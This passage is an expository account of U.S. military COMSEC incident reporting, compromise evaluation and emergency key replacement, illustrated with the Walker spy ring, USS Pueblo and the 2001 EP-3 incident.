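NIST's online glossary reproduces a national definition with a fourth category, incidents involving protective technology or packages. These are the canisters, seals and special bags that show whether anyone has opened them. The Navy counts such cases as physical incidents but requires special handling. Staff must wrap and seal a suspect item together with its packaging, lock it in the most secure storage available and leave it alone until NSA sends instructions. If they suspect a hidden listening device, they mustn't discuss it nearby or do anything that would alert whoever planted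 it.

### Suspicion is enough

None of these categories requires proof that an outsider obtained a key. The Navy's *COMSEC Management for Commanding Officers Handbook* (NCMS, 2015) requires a report regardless of whether the account manager or the manager's supervisor believes an incident occurred. It uses "insecurity" only for an incident that officials have investigated and found to have put the material or the communications at risk. In 1995, the U.S. Air Force likewise required anyone "detecting or suspecting" an incident to report it.

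The threshold for reporting is low because the person who finds a fault rarely has enough information to dismiss it. A clerk who finds a canister with a damaged seal doesn't know whether another station found one last week. The Air Force gave this as its reason for wanting reports of even minor incidents, which often reveal a weakness when compared with other reports.

Missing paperwork can create an incident by itself. If a unit can't produce a record it should have of destroying or transferring key, NCMS requires it to treat the key as lost. In most such cases somebody has probably just misfiled a form, but the account manager can't tell from the missing record whether the key was stolen.

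The unit that discovers an incident reports it, even if another unit caused it. For instance, when someone ships keys by an unapproved method, the recipient usually reports it. The rule is sensible because the sender either doesn't know about the mistake or has a reason not to report it.

### The deadlines

The time allowed to report an incident depends mainly on when the key is due for use. The Navy gives a unit 24 hours from discovery if the key is in force or takes effect within 15 days. The same limit applies, whatever the key's dates, to incidents involving espionage, theft, tampering, sabotage, unauthorized copying, or material for nuclear command and control. A unit has 48 hours for keys that take effect later, superseded keys, and keys held in reserve, and 72 hours for everything else.

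Suppose station C mislays August's canister on 10 July. The first August key is 22 days from use, so the station has 48 hours to report. If it mislays the canister on 20 July, the first key is 12 days from use, so the station has 24 hours. If someone photographs the keys, the station has 24 hours on either date.

The Air Force's older deadlines, which are now history, differed mostly for the most urgent keys.

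| What the incident involves | Air Force, 1995 | Air Force, 2000 | Navy, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key in force | 4 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Key due within 15 days | 24 hours | 48 hours | 24 hours |
| Espionage, tampering, sabotage or unauthorized copying | Urgent, with no separate hour limit | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Later, superseded or reserve key | 48 hours | 48 hours | 48 hours |
| Anything else | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |

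The difference between a four-hour and a 24-hour reporting limit matters most for a daily key. If station C discovers at noon on Tuesday that it has lost that day's key, it must report by 4 p.m. under a four-hour limit, while the net still has eight hours left on the key. Under a 24-hour limit, the report may not go out until noon on Wednesday, twelve hours after the key expired. The controlling authority still learns that someone may be able to read Tuesday's messages and that the other keys in the canister may need replacing, but too late to stop anyone from using Tuesday's key. If a monthly key is lost halfway through its life, a day's delay uses up only about a fifteenth of the time it has left.

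Each of these deadlines starts when the incident is discovered. If a key disappears in July and nobody notices until an inventory in December, a report within 24 hours of the inventory is on time. The deadlines therefore limit the damage only if people check their keys often.

NCMS holds a unit to the same reporting deadlines while the unit or the Navy's criminal investigators conduct an inquiry. If a report through ordinary message channels might harm an investigation, the unit has to contact NSA or NCMS by another secure route. Otherwise, a spy who works in naval communications, as John Walker did, might read the report of the theft.

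In its 2000 instruction, the U.S. Air Force also told its people not to delay a report to gather more facts. The user first secures any loose material, then tells the unit officer responsible for it. That officer passes only the readily available facts to the COMSEC manager, since later reports can add what is missing.

Newer service rules exist, and their deadlines may differ from those in the table. An Air Force Technical Applications Center instruction on secure voice equipment (AFTAC, 2021), still current in February 2025, refers staff to a later manual on COMSEC operations, AFMAN 17-1302-O. STIG Viewer's *COMSEC Training* (2026) reproduces an inspection checklist for training COMSEC users that cites NSA's Policy Manual 3-16 and the 2021 Department of Defense instruction.

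### What goes into a report

Every Navy COMSEC incident requires an initial report. The unit sends an amplifying report when it learns something significant or when the evaluating authority asks for more information, and a final report only if that authority requests one.

The final report has to set out the results of every inquiry and what the unit has done to prevent a repeat. It is due within 30 days, but two NCMS articles differ on whether that period starts from the initial report or from the last amplifying report, which could be weeks later.

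An initial report has eleven numbered paragraphs, and the writer must fill in each one or mark it not applicable:

1. the account number of the unit at fault
2. the key or equipment, including its edition, classification and controlling authority
3. the duty positions and clearances of the people involved (with names only for personnel incidents)
4. what happened, in order
5. further details that depend on the type of incident
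6. what the unit has done to limit the damage
7. whether an investigation has begun
8. any damage assessment
9. whether the unit will file a form to correct its accounts
10. someone who can answer questions
11. the dates of the last audit and self-assessment

The fifth paragraph contains much of the information an evaluator needs to work out what a thief could have gained. If a unit has used an expired key, it estimates how long it did so and how much traffic it sent. If key was lost at sea, the unit reports the position and depth, whether the container was weighted, whether foreign ships were nearby and how likely an unfriendly country is to salvage it. If key was lost ashore, the unit reports when someone last saw it and how the unit disposes of its waste paper, since key tape can end up in the rubbish.

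The report usually goes for action to the controlling authority, NSA or both, depending on the type of incident. NCMS, the evaluating authority, the unit's superiors and its regular audit team get copies. The Navy's criminal investigators also get a copy if classified material is lost.

The Navy classifies nearly all of these messages as at least Confidential, presumably because an enemy could learn from them which stolen keys were worth trying. After sending a report with a 24-hour deadline, the unit must keep someone who knows the details available for questions.

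### The unlocked safe on USS Shellback

NCMS prints a sample report from a fictional destroyer, USS Shellback, dated 30 September 2016. During a routine spot check of the radio room, somebody found that one of the two people on watch had left. The safe that held the keys was shut, but nobody had spun the dial to lock it. One person had been alone with the contents for about ten minutes.

The ship's crew took a full inventory and found everything present and intact. They had removed only the current segment from its canister. The room was a restricted area with a coded lock, an access list and a visitors' log. The crew reported the case as a physical incident to the controlling authority for action, with copies to NSA, NCMS and four other recipients.

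The ship had to report the incident because the key had been outside the required physical control, even though nobody had lost anything and both watchkeepers held Top Secret clearances for a key classified only Secret. The details about the canister help whoever judges the case work out how much key could have been exposed. If the remaining segments were still sealed, a dishonest watchkeeper could have copied one segment in those ten minutes, but not the rest of the edition unless he also defeated the packaging.

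The report has some flaws as a model. It omits the date and time of the spot check, so the controlling authority can't tell which segment was in force or whether the ship met its 24-hour deadline. It also lacks an estimate of how likely it was that an unauthorized person got to the key, which NCMS asks for in this kind of case.

The last paragraph also dates the latest audit to July 2013 and the latest self-assessment to September 2013. The Navy audits each account every 24 months and requires a self-assessment twice a year, so going by these dates, Shellback's audit was about fourteen months overdue. Most likely someone updated the heading of an old example and forgot the rest. In a real report, an evaluator would want to ask about those dates.

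### Faults too small to report, and losses in battle

The services put lesser faults, such as an unsigned form, in a lower tier called practices dangerous to security, because NSA's evaluators would have trouble finding the serious cases if every fault were reported to them. These practices don't count as incidents but could endanger keys if they continued. The U.S. Air Force treated them as incidents until its 1995 instruction separated the two.

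Navy units must record each such practice within 72 hours. They report most of them only to the commanding officer. They report three kinds outside the command, but not to NSA. One of the three is accidentally destroying a key that the unit needs replaced.

An event's tier often depends on one extra fact. A torn outer wrapper is a dangerous practice if the inner one is intact, but a torn inner wrapper on a package of keys is an incident. A cipher device erasing its keys for no apparent reason is a dangerous practice unless there are other signs that someone tampered with it.

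The services have also differed over how to classify using a key before its effective date without the controlling authority's consent. It is a cryptographic incident under NCMS's rules, but the Air Force counted it as a dangerous practice. Any comparison of the two services' incident totals would have to allow for this.

Navy units have less paperwork to complete in combat. On urgent tactical deployments, a unit that has lost key and doesn't suspect espionage may send a short report of who, what, where, when and how. During actual hostilities, a unit must immediately tell the controlling authority about lost key by the fastest means available, but it doesn't have to file an incident report if the key was due for replacement within 48 hours and nobody suspects espionage.

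This exception makes sense for future traffic, because a daily key will expire before most of the usual addressees could do anything useful, but it doesn't address messages the enemy has already recorded. The U.S. Air Force partly dealt with this by requiring units to send a later summary listing the date and place of each loss, so that someone could still work out which traffic was exposed. The Navy's version has no such requirement.

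### Why people stay silent

The scheme depends on people reporting their own mistakes. If Shellback's missing watchkeeper had come back before the spot check, locked the safe and said nothing, the two might have been the only people who ever knew. Reporting it would have brought them embarrassment and an inquiry, with no personal benefit.

The Navy tries to reduce this fear. According to NCMS, commands should not discipline anyone for reporting an incident unless the incident resulted from that person's willful or gross neglect. This protection is fairly weak, because "should not" is softer than the "must" used in many of the other rules, and the person's own command may well decide whether the neglect was gross. Leaving out names also helps little on a ship, where everyone knows who was supervising the radio watch. The Air Force's inquiry officer had to identify at least one person accountable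 for the incident.

Reporting incidents can also affect an account manager's career. In its handbook, NCMS tells commanding officers to comment on account managers' performance in their fitness reports and evaluations. A manager who files six honest reports may look worse in an evaluation than one who files none, and the superiors of the captain who signs it receive copies of the incident reports. The manual's sample memorandum about a dangerous practice, which concerns two forms with missing signatures, gives the account manager's name as "I. B. Introuble", so its writer evidently knew how these memoranda feel to the people who sign them.

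Inspections catch some of what people don't report. Every month, account managers spot-check the work centres they supply. Commanding officers arrange a check every quarter, and units inventory their keys twice a year. These checks work best on faults that leave a trace. The next inventory will reveal a missing canister, but not that a safe stood unlocked for ten minutes. With an audit every 24 months, a fault that only the auditors would recognize would go unnoticed for a year on average, even if it left a trace.

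Over-reporting is also a problem. As an illustration, if a thousand accounts each filed two reports a year, NCMS would open about eight cases every working day, many of them for missing forms. To reduce the load, the Navy lets a unit combine incidents of the same category found in one inspection. NCMS also closes a case 30 days after the latest report unless the evaluating authority has asked for a final report. This limits the backlog, but a case that an overworked evaluator never reviewed could close the same way as one that an evaluator examined and found harmless.

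Failing to report an incident seems more dangerous than reporting one unnecessarily. An unnecessary report wastes a few hours, while an unreported theft can leave a key in use until its scheduled end, with the recorded traffic never reviewed. The lower reporting tier can also hide patterns. If cipher devices on ten ships erased themselves for no apparent reason in the same week, each ship could treat the fault as a local matter, and NSA might not hear of any of them. An automated system could avoid this by collecting reports of minor faults centrally and sending only unusual patterns to a person.

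The Air Force's COMSEC office compiled incident totals and main causes every six months, and NCMS publishes a trend analysis twice a year on the military's classified network. But report counts don't show how many incidents go unreported, because a unit with no incidents on file may be careful or may be hiding them. A better test is to compare a unit's self-assessments with outside auditors' findings. NCMS expects no significant disparity between the two if the unit has assessed itself objectively, so a large gap would suggest that people there are missing faults or hiding them.

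## Judging whether a key was compromised

After a unit reports an incident, an official has to judge whether an adversary may have the key. The official usually has little evidence, because a spy who copies a key hides the fact and a clerk who loses one often can't say when it went missing.

NCMS gives Navy evaluators two verdicts, "compromise" and "no compromise". They decide on the preponderance of the evidence, meaning whichever is more likely. The definition of compromise covers disclosure to an unauthorized person, and also a breach of security policy in which someone discloses, alters, destroys or loses something without authorization. Evaluators can therefore find a compromise when a station loses a key, even if nobody has shown that an outsider has it.

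### Two verdicts or three

In 2000 the U.S. Air Force still used three verdicts. "Compromise" meant that the material was irretrievably lost, or that there was clear proof that an unauthorized person could get at it. "No compromise" required clear proof that no unauthorized person could. Every case in between was "compromise cannot be ruled out".

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a visitor copied a key. Under its scheme, the Air Force would find that compromise cannot be ruled out. The Navy judges by the preponderance of the evidence, so it would find no compromise. If the estimate rises to 70%, the Air Force's verdict stays the same and the Navy's changes to compromise.

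Allowing only two verdicts forces the evaluator to decide, but the verdict doesn't show how doubtful they were. Someone who reads the file years later, perhaps after a spy's arrest, can't tell a case with a 1% chance of theft from one with a 45% chance. The third verdict also remains in the Navy manual's rule on photographed keys, which requires units to send copies of the photographs to NSA if the verdict is compromise or "compromise cannot be ruled out". That wording is presumably left over from an earlier edition.

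### Lost keys, visitors and absent sailors

NCMS says that these judgements are often subjective, even for experienced evaluators who have all the facts. It therefore gives standard answers for the most common incidents, and the Air Force's guide had nearly the same answers.

A key counts as compromised if it is lost, if somebody probably destroyed it without recording the destruction, or if it went missing and later turned up and nobody can be sure that it was secure throughout. Suppose station C can't find August's canister on 10 July, and two days later a colleague finds it in an unlocked desk in another office. The key counts as compromised even if the canister's seal is intact, which suggests that nobody opened it. If the canister had been behind another box in the same locked safe all along, the evaluator could reasonably find no compromise.

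Unauthorized access counts as a compromise if the person had the capability and opportunity to learn the key in detail or to alter it. For example, an uncleared technician might spend twenty minutes repairing the air conditioning in C's radio room while Tuesday's key segment lies on a desk. If he was alone, the key counts as compromised, whether or not he looked at the segment. It does not if an operator with authorized access watched him, or if the segment had been locked away instead. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as when the operator was watching him but took a phone call.

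When someone with access to keys goes absent without leave, the unit must inventory all the keying material that person could have reached. If it is all there and nothing points to theft or defection, the Navy considers it not compromised. If even one segment is missing, the material counts as compromised. The Air Force was more cautious in 2000 and rated an unexplained absence as "compromise cannot be ruled out".

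The Navy's answer is probably right for most absences, since sailors overstay leave for many reasons unrelated to keys. But an inventory accounts only for the original keys, so it would not reveal that an operator had photographed them before leaving.

The same problem arises with the unlocked safe on the fictional USS Shellback, where one watchkeeper was alone with the keys for ten minutes. NCMS gives no verdict for that report. An evaluator would probably find no compromise, because nothing was missing and the watchkeeper had the necessary clearance, even though the watchkeeper had time to photograph a key segment.

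### Why lost keys get the harsher verdict

Suppose one in every hundred mislaid canisters ends up with an adversary. An evaluator who judged only by those odds would rule "no compromise" in all hundred cases, which would be right 99 times but miss the one actual compromise.

Treating all hundred as compromised and replacing the keys would mean 99 needless replacements. That is still worthwhile if the one necessary replacement prevents more harm than all hundred cost. If a replacement costs *C* and would prevent harm *L* in the event of a theft, replacement is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft is above *C*/*L*. Replacing keys only when theft is more likely than not makes sense only if *L* is about twice *C*.

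When only three stations use a key and they have a spare canister on the shelf, replacing the key takes a few hours' work, while a stolen canister could expose weeks of orders. Replacement might therefore be justified even if the probability of compromise is well below 1%. With three hundred stations spread across an ocean, replacing the key might cut off several ships in the middle of an operation, so a commander could reasonably want stronger evidence of compromise first.

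A fixed answer also makes it harder for a controlling authority to avoid rekeying its own net by deciding that the canister was accidentally shredded.

The U.S. Air Force dealt with the difference in consequences more directly by separating the verdict on compromise from the decision to replace the key. A controlling authority could order a precautionary replacement on the first report, and the evaluator could still find no compromise later. The authority could also decline to replace a key judged compromised if replacement was unwarranted or not feasible. This arrangement seems better than relying on the verdict alone, because replacement is most useful early, usually before the evidence arrives.

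Air Force evaluators had 24 hours to judge or respond to a report about a key in force, 48 hours for a future or superseded key, and five working days for most other incidents. If the first report lacked enough information for a judgement, the limit ran from a later report. Another 24 hours were allowed for reporting, so a verdict on a daily key could come two days after the discovery and still be on time.

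Some cases take much longer. NCMS publishes a sample closing message for another Shellback incident, which the ship reported on 14 July 2016. NSA's finding of no compromise is dated 7 August, more than three weeks later. The message closes the case unless new information could change the assessment.

### Working out what an adversary could read

After a key is judged compromised, someone has to assess the damage, because a test key may expose nothing while a key for a fleet-wide broadcast may expose every order sent that day.

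The assessor starts by listing the exposed keys and the days they were in use. The segment on the desk in C's radio room puts all of Tuesday's traffic at every station at risk. If a key-encryption key was exposed, the list also includes every traffic key that the net encrypted with it and sent.

When it isn't clear which keys were exposed, the details of the incident help narrow them down. In cases of suspected espionage, NCMS asks which cipher systems the person had recent access to and whether that access included the keys. After a spacecraft accident, it asks whether the lost key was unique to the mission or also used elsewhere. After an air crash, the Air Force wanted to know the most likely fate of each unrecovered item, such as whether it burned, the enemy took it, or uncleared rescuers handed it to the security police.

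The next step is to establish what the key protected. A unit that has misused a key estimates the amount and type of traffic and describes the link, including whether it joined two stations or a whole net. The estimates depend on the stations' records. If a station kept no log of its messages, nobody may be able to reconstruct what it sent.

An adversary also needs a recording of the encrypted traffic. If the traffic was broadcast by radio across an ocean, the assessor should assume that he has one, since receivers are cheap and listening leaves no trace. To record traffic on a cable inside a guarded building, he would have had to install a tap. An inspection might find it, but finding no tap doesn't rule out one that was removed earlier.

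Finally, the assessor has to consider which messages could still be useful to an adversary. Last week's patrol order may already be worthless, but a report on how well American sonar detects Soviet submarines could be useful for years. Commanders can respond to some disclosures by changing a future route or warning an informant, but they can't undo an adversary's knowledge of a weapon's weakness.

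### John Walker's copies

This process depends on someone noticing that something is wrong. John Walker, a U.S. Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union for about 17 years without triggering it.

Walker began spying in 1967 or early 1968 (accounts differ), when he drove from Norfolk, Virginia, to the Soviet Embassy in Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Whitworth Had 'Larceny in His Heart,' Walker Says*, he later testified that he brought a top secret key list for the KL-47, a cipher machine widely used on ships, submarines and shore bases. The KGB's station chief compared the list with NSA papers from another spy and found that the markings and format matched (USNI News, 2014). The list gave the following month's settings, so the Navy could have replaced them before use if anyone had known they were compromised.

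In January 1968 North Korea captured the spy ship USS Pueblo, which carried the KW-7, the cipher machine American forces used most. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the services knew that the Soviets had the machine's secrets but assumed that their messages were safe as long as the Soviets lacked the key lists, which John Walker was selling to them.

Walker's most important recruit was Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman and close friend. *United States v. Whitworth* (1988), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, dates the recruitment to September 1974. Walker said the buyers might be an ally such as Israel. Whitworth photographed keys and messages at a base in the Indian Ocean, on three ships and at an air station in California, where he worked from a van in the car park. Walker, who retired from the Navy in 1976, passed the film to the Soviets about twice a year.

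The keys changed every day, but this gave little protection against Whitworth, who could photograph them in bulk. His pay suggests that his most valuable posting was the supply ship Niagara Falls, where he was the custodian of keys used by several ships. He received $124,000 for roughly one year there, compared with $76,000 for about two years on the aircraft carrier Constellation.

In May 1984 someone signing as "RUS" confessed to espionage in a letter to the FBI in San Francisco. Prosecutors later used the RUS letters as evidence against Whitworth. Most accounts credit Walker's former wife with exposing the ring by reporting him. Walker had made an estimated $1 million by the time the FBI arrested him on 20 May 1985, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *"On This Date in History" Calendar* (2024).

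The Los Angeles Times' *Spy's Long Sentence Upheld* reported that Walker pleaded guilty and received a life sentence. A jury convicted Whitworth in 1986, and the judge sentenced him to 365 years. The other two members of the spy ring were Walker's brother Arthur and son Michael.

None of the Navy's current presumptions would have revealed the copying. The originals Whitworth copied stayed in place, so an inventory would have found nothing missing. He was authorized to handle them, so his access wasn't an incident. Unauthorized photography must be reported within a day of its discovery, but the Navy didn't discover Whitworth's photography.

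*John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) reprints the abstract of Major Laura Heath's 2001 thesis on the Walker case. Heath found that far too many people had access to the keys, and that the auditing methods were "incapable, even in theory" of detecting illicit copying. More frequent inventories wouldn't have solved this, because copying a key doesn't change the count.

### Seventeen years of traffic

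The Navy initially underestimated the damage. Captain Esmond Smith (1997), in *Ultra and the Walker Case*, recounts that the Chief of Naval Operations called the problem "bounded" a month after the arrests. After defecting later that summer, the KGB officer Vitaly Yurchenko told the FBI that Walker's material had let the Soviets decipher more than a million messages, or about 160 a day over 17 years. Smith thought they could probably have read many more.

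Nobody could establish exactly which messages the Soviets had read. The keys reached them months late, so Smith doubted that most of the messages had much tactical value. He thought the worst damage came from what the Soviet Navy learned about its own inferiority and about the direction of American weapons and sensor development. Emergency key replacement in 1985, even if done perfectly, could not have undone that damage.

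One warning sign was that Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right places and times to watch American exercises. Investigators usually blamed careless talk or predictable operations. Rich Haver, a senior naval intelligence analyst, reportedly suspected from the early 1970s that something was wrong, but he had no proof.

Smith compares this with the German Navy's failure in the Second World War to realize that Britain was reading its Enigma traffic. The German service that investigated the suspicions also ran the ciphers. Smith suggests NSA may have had a similar bias, looking for every other explanation before questioning its own systems. Replacing those systems worldwide would also have been enormously expensive, and Walker and Whitworth could have passed the changes to Moscow.

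Smith proposed a permanent Defense Department committee to follow up unexplained foreign behaviour that might point to a communications leak. The committee would fill a gap, because an evaluator who sees only one unit's incident report can't know that a Soviet ship was waiting at last month's exercise.

### What changed after the arrests

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered a cut in the number of secret clearances within weeks, Wilson and Marcus reported in *Navy Says Fleet Code Breached* (1985). He also set up a review under a retired general, Richard Stilwell. The Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices found in *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (November 1985) that people who handled cryptographic material faced no special eligibility criteria. Only people with access to nuclear weapons were formally monitored for trustworthiness and stability.

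The commission recommended a special access programme for people with continuing access to large quantities of cryptographic material or to especially sensitive uses of it. It also recommended a general policy against working alone where top secret material was in use or stored, and bag searches at military installations. These recommendations may not all have become rules, but the U.S. Army has a cryptographic access programme today.

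The Navy now treats lone access to unencrypted top secret key as an incident, with limited exceptions. One commenter on a post by Schneier (2005) recalled that two-person control began after Walker's arrest and became a "scheduling nightmare".

Two-person control makes secret copying harder because a spy needs either a moment alone or a willing partner. If one custodian in a thousand would sell keys, the chance that two randomly chosen custodians both would is one in a million. But partners aren't always chosen at random; Walker recruited a friend, his brother and his son.

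Electronic key also allows a check that paper key did not, because some equipment records what its users do. The Navy treats it as an incident if those records go unreviewed for more than six months. If reviews are six months apart, an illicit copy that appears in the log would go unexamined for three months on average, and the reviewer would still have to recognize it as illicit. The log must also still exist when investigators need it. Microsoft lacked the logs it needed when it tried, and failed, to establish how intruders had obtained a signing key they used in 2023.

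## Replacing a key in an emergency

A controlling authority can replace a key before a compromise is confirmed. Under U.S. Army doctrine, substantial evidence of a compromise is normally enough for the authority to announce a precautionary supersession and bring an uncompromised key into use early.

The Army wants each controlling authority to have a replacement plan ready, because a thief can read more the longer replacement takes. The Army's doctrine manual is advisory, but it outlines fairly clearly what the plan has to cover. Where the manual conflicts with the Army's COMSEC regulation, the regulation takes precedence.

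### From the warning to the traffic review

Suppose someone has stolen the key that stations A, B and C are using. The controlling authority first has to warn all three over a second channel with its own keys. If it used the channel that the stolen key protects, the thief would read the warning and learn that someone had noticed the theft. He could also pose as one of the stations and send a message cancelling the key change.

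The order then has to specify which key to load and when to start using it. Before an Army net control station sends a key by radio, it tells the recipients when it will transmit, which circuit the key is for and what to do with it. It also gives the key's label, classification and period of use.

The quickest replacement is a reserve key that the stations already hold. If each has September's canister, the controlling authority can tell them to open it in August without sending out anything secret. The stations will then run out of key about a month early unless the next delivery comes sooner. The reserve must also be uncompromised. If C kept both canisters in the safe that the thief opened, no station on the net can use September's key.

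Without a usable reserve, someone has to make and deliver new key. Making it is quick, because Army accounts can generate traditional keys on their own workstations, but delivery can take much longer. The U.S. military's courier service carries most COMSEC material on regularly scheduled missions. A unit that can't wait may request a special shipment at its own expense, but the courier may want to meet its people at an agreed place, which could be days away for a ship in mid-ocean.

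Over-the-air rekeying avoids the journey if the stations already hold a safe key-encryption key. The net control station contacts them so their operators can prepare the equipment, then sends the new traffic key and tells them when to switch. It can also send a key for later use to a fill device, a handheld unit that stores keys and loads them into radios. With some transfer methods, the recipient has to type in the key's dates, and the Army warns operators to take care because errors are easy to make.

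Some stations will miss the change because a radio is broken or a ship is keeping radio silence. The standard user manual for over-the-air rekeying has procedures for failed attempts and for stations that rejoin late. The other stations have to stop communicating with them until they have the new key, because if A keeps using the old key to stay in contact with C, the thief can keep listening too.

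Once the net has switched to the new key, its members destroy the old one, normally within 12 hours. The Army requires two cleared people to be present throughout the destruction and prepare a report. Electronic copies are easy to overlook. When an Army account sends encrypted keys by e-mail, for example, the files stay in the recipient's mailbox and on the workstation. Destroying every copy prevents a station from loading the old key by mistake.

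Finally, if the case warrants it, the controlling authority orders a review of the messages the stations sent under the stolen key, so that commanders can learn which plans an enemy may know.

### When the thief has the key-encryption key

Over-the-air rekeying fails if the thief also has the key-encryption key, which protects new keys during delivery. Suppose he has copied both that key and the traffic key from C. The net control station generates a new traffic key, encrypts it under the key-encryption key and broadcasts it. A, B and C decrypt the broadcast and switch to the new key, but the thief can decrypt it too and goes on listening. The station could repeat this every hour without shutting him out, and its staff might believe they had solved the problem.

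Some Army equipment can turn an old key-encryption key into a new one by a fixed calculation. This doesn't help either, because anyone with the old key and similar equipment can do the same calculation.

The stations need a new key-encryption key, sent by a route that the stolen key doesn't protect, and this is usually slow. The Army approves loading an unencrypted key-encryption key into a radio or similar equipment only from a fill device. If one technician can visit ten sites a day, reaching three hundred stations takes a month.

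Giving each station its own key-encryption key limits the damage from a leak. If only station C's has leaked, the net control station can exclude C over the air by encrypting the new traffic key separately for every other station. With three hundred outstations, that takes 299 messages instead of one broadcast, or about five hours at one a minute, but it's still far faster than a month of visits. If all the stations shared one key-encryption key, anyone who had captured C could decrypt the message meant for the others.

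Asymmetric keys offer a similar advantage. When one Army account sends keys to another, it encrypts them with the recipient's public key, so someone who steals one account's private key can't decrypt keys sent to other accounts.

### What the commander can choose

The normal response is to replace the key immediately. The case for doing so is strongest when the key has weeks left in its cryptoperiod and every station already has the replacement. Stations without the replacement lose contact, which can do more immediate harm than the theft. The Army lets a commander choose among four alternatives when replacement isn't feasible or the operational risk is unacceptable.

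One option is to extend the life of the current key, provided it is still secret. If someone steals August's canister on 31 July, the stations can keep using that day's key until a new August edition arrives. They stay in contact and the stolen keys don't let the thief read their messages, but more traffic is encrypted under a single key.

The commander can also exclude the stations that don't have the replacement key and can't get it. The rest of the net is then secure again, and if an enemy has captured an excluded station, the commander would want it off the net anyway. Exclusion is a poor choice if the excluded station is the one that most needs orders.

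Suspending the net also stops the leak at once, even before a replacement key exists. That makes sense if the messages can wait or the stations have another secure channel. Otherwise, people may start using ordinary phones or unencrypted radio, which is worse than using a key that an enemy might have.

The remaining option is to keep using the compromised key. The Army allows this if the next scheduled key change will come before an emergency change could be made, if changing the key might harm operations, or if no replacement exists. The key still gives some protection, because most eavesdroppers won't have it. But operators need to know it's compromised so they can keep their most sensitive messages off the channel.

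The manual isn't entirely clear about who decides. In one paragraph, the controlling authority advises the commander, who decides whether to begin an emergency supersession, but in the next, the controlling authority normally announces one itself. In practice the difference may be small, because the controlling authority is usually a commander or someone the commander appointed. Under the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 33-215*, NSA advised controlling authorities on the logistic impact of a supersession, which a local official might well underestimate.

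In U.S. Army Europe, the decision whether to supersede a key passed to a counterintelligence office when a foreign intelligence service might be involved. Presumably, a sudden key change could warn a spy that investigators suspected him. Waiting may help them catch him, but he can read everything sent under the key in the meantime.

### One day's key or a month's

Emergency replacement of a single daily key is often pointless, because the key may expire before the 24-hour report is due. Even if C discovers a theft at noon and reports it at once, a replacement that takes more than twelve hours to arrange will arrive after the key has expired. The thief gets one day of the net's traffic, and the main remaining task is to work out what that traffic contained.

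Losing a canister is much more serious. Suppose a burglar steals C's August canister, which holds all 31 daily keys, on the morning of 1 August, and his employer records the channel all month. C notices the loss at noon and reports it at noon on 2 August. If the other stations have a safe reserve edition and C can get a copy that day, the net can switch at midnight, and the thief can read two days of traffic. If a courier takes ten days to deliver the new edition, the thief can read twelve days of traffic.

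The table adds a case in which C doesn't notice the loss until noon on 20 August. The stations are assumed to keep transmitting until they have the new key.

| C notices the loss | How the replacement arrives | New key in use from | Days the thief can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August | Already in reserve | 3 August | 2 |
| 1 August | Ten days by courier | 13 August | 12 |
| 20 August | Already in reserve | 22 August | 21 |
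| 20 August | Ten days by courier | 1 September | 31 |
| Never | No replacement | 1 September, as scheduled | 31 |

In the fourth case the courier arrives just as the regular September key takes effect, so the emergency edition achieves nothing. The loss goes unnoticed for 19 days and the courier takes ten, so checking the canisters more often may help more than hiring a faster courier.

Suspending the net would protect secrecy better than any of these. If the stations stopped transmitting at noon on 1 August, the thief could read only that morning's messages. Whether that's worth up to twelve days of silence depends on what the net is for.

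### USS Pueblo, 1968

USS Pueblo, the spy ship that North Korea captured on 23 January 1968, had orders to carry as little key as possible. The Navy's commander in Japan told the ship to keep only the current edition and two months' reserve for a short list of systems, and to hand in everything else. NSA's *Cryptographic Damage Assessment*, which the agency declassified in 2012, reports that the ship still had many keys from November and December 1967, even though Navy rules required the custodian to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month.

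The captain ordered the material destroyed just after the North Koreans opened fire. Nobody had been assigned to empty the safe that held most of the keys, so 10 to 15 minutes passed before anyone began. The crew had tried burning papers in waste cans below, but the smoke forced them to move the cans out on deck. The men who helped there couldn't tell one cryptographic document from another. Work nearly stopped when gunfire wounded several of them, one fatally, about half an hour before the North Koreans boarded. Two bags of keys and papers that the crew meant to throw overboard stayed on the deck.

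The crew couldn't say afterwards what they had burned. They could account for two of the 36 books of key cards on board and probably part of a third. NSA could confirm the destruction of only three documents, which somebody in the radio shack had tied to a toolbox and thrown into the sea. It had to presume that North Korea had captured all the other keys.

Smashing the machines didn't work well either. In February 1969 NSA staff hammered three wired inserts of a type used in the ship's broadcast receivers, as the crew had described. They pieced all three back together in about 30 minutes.

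The response ashore was much faster. On 24 January American authorities told every holder of the captured cipher-machine keys to stop using them immediately. They told holders of the captured tactical codes and authentication tables to use them as little as possible until replacements arrived on 1 March. New editions replaced the machine keys for future months, so the capture of those keys exposed no traffic. But anyone who had recorded messages that other stations sent under the January machine keys, from the 1st to the 24th, could use the captured keys to read them.

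The old keys did more damage, and nobody in Washington knew about it for almost a year. A Navy office had mailed the ship a list authorizing their destruction, but the Post Office returned it as undeliverable. The rules required the custodian to destroy the keys even without the list, so officials assumed that he had, and nobody ordered a review of the November and December traffic. They learned that he had not when they debriefed the freed crew in December 1968 and January 1969.

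NSA estimated that about 117,000 messages from those two months were exposed. The estimate excludes traffic from the KW-7, a widely used cipher machine, because there were no counts for it. NSA doubted that North Korea could have intercepted and filed so many messages, but thought that the Soviet Union could have. With a prompt review, commanders could have learned which of their plans to treat as compromised.

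John Walker was also selling key lists undetected by then, so some of the replacement keys may have leaked as well.

### The EP-3 on Hainan, 2001

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with a U.S. Navy EP-3, a surveillance aircraft carrying 24 people, over the South China Sea. The EP-3 landed 29 minutes later at an airfield on the Chinese island of Hainan. The crew stayed on board for about 26 more minutes before leaving the aircraft to the Chinese military.

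The most detailed account of the losses is the EP-3 Cryptologic Assessment Team's *10th Anniversary Edition EP-3 Damage Assessment*, which specialists from NSA and the armed services finished in July 2001. The Intercept published a leaked copy in 2017.

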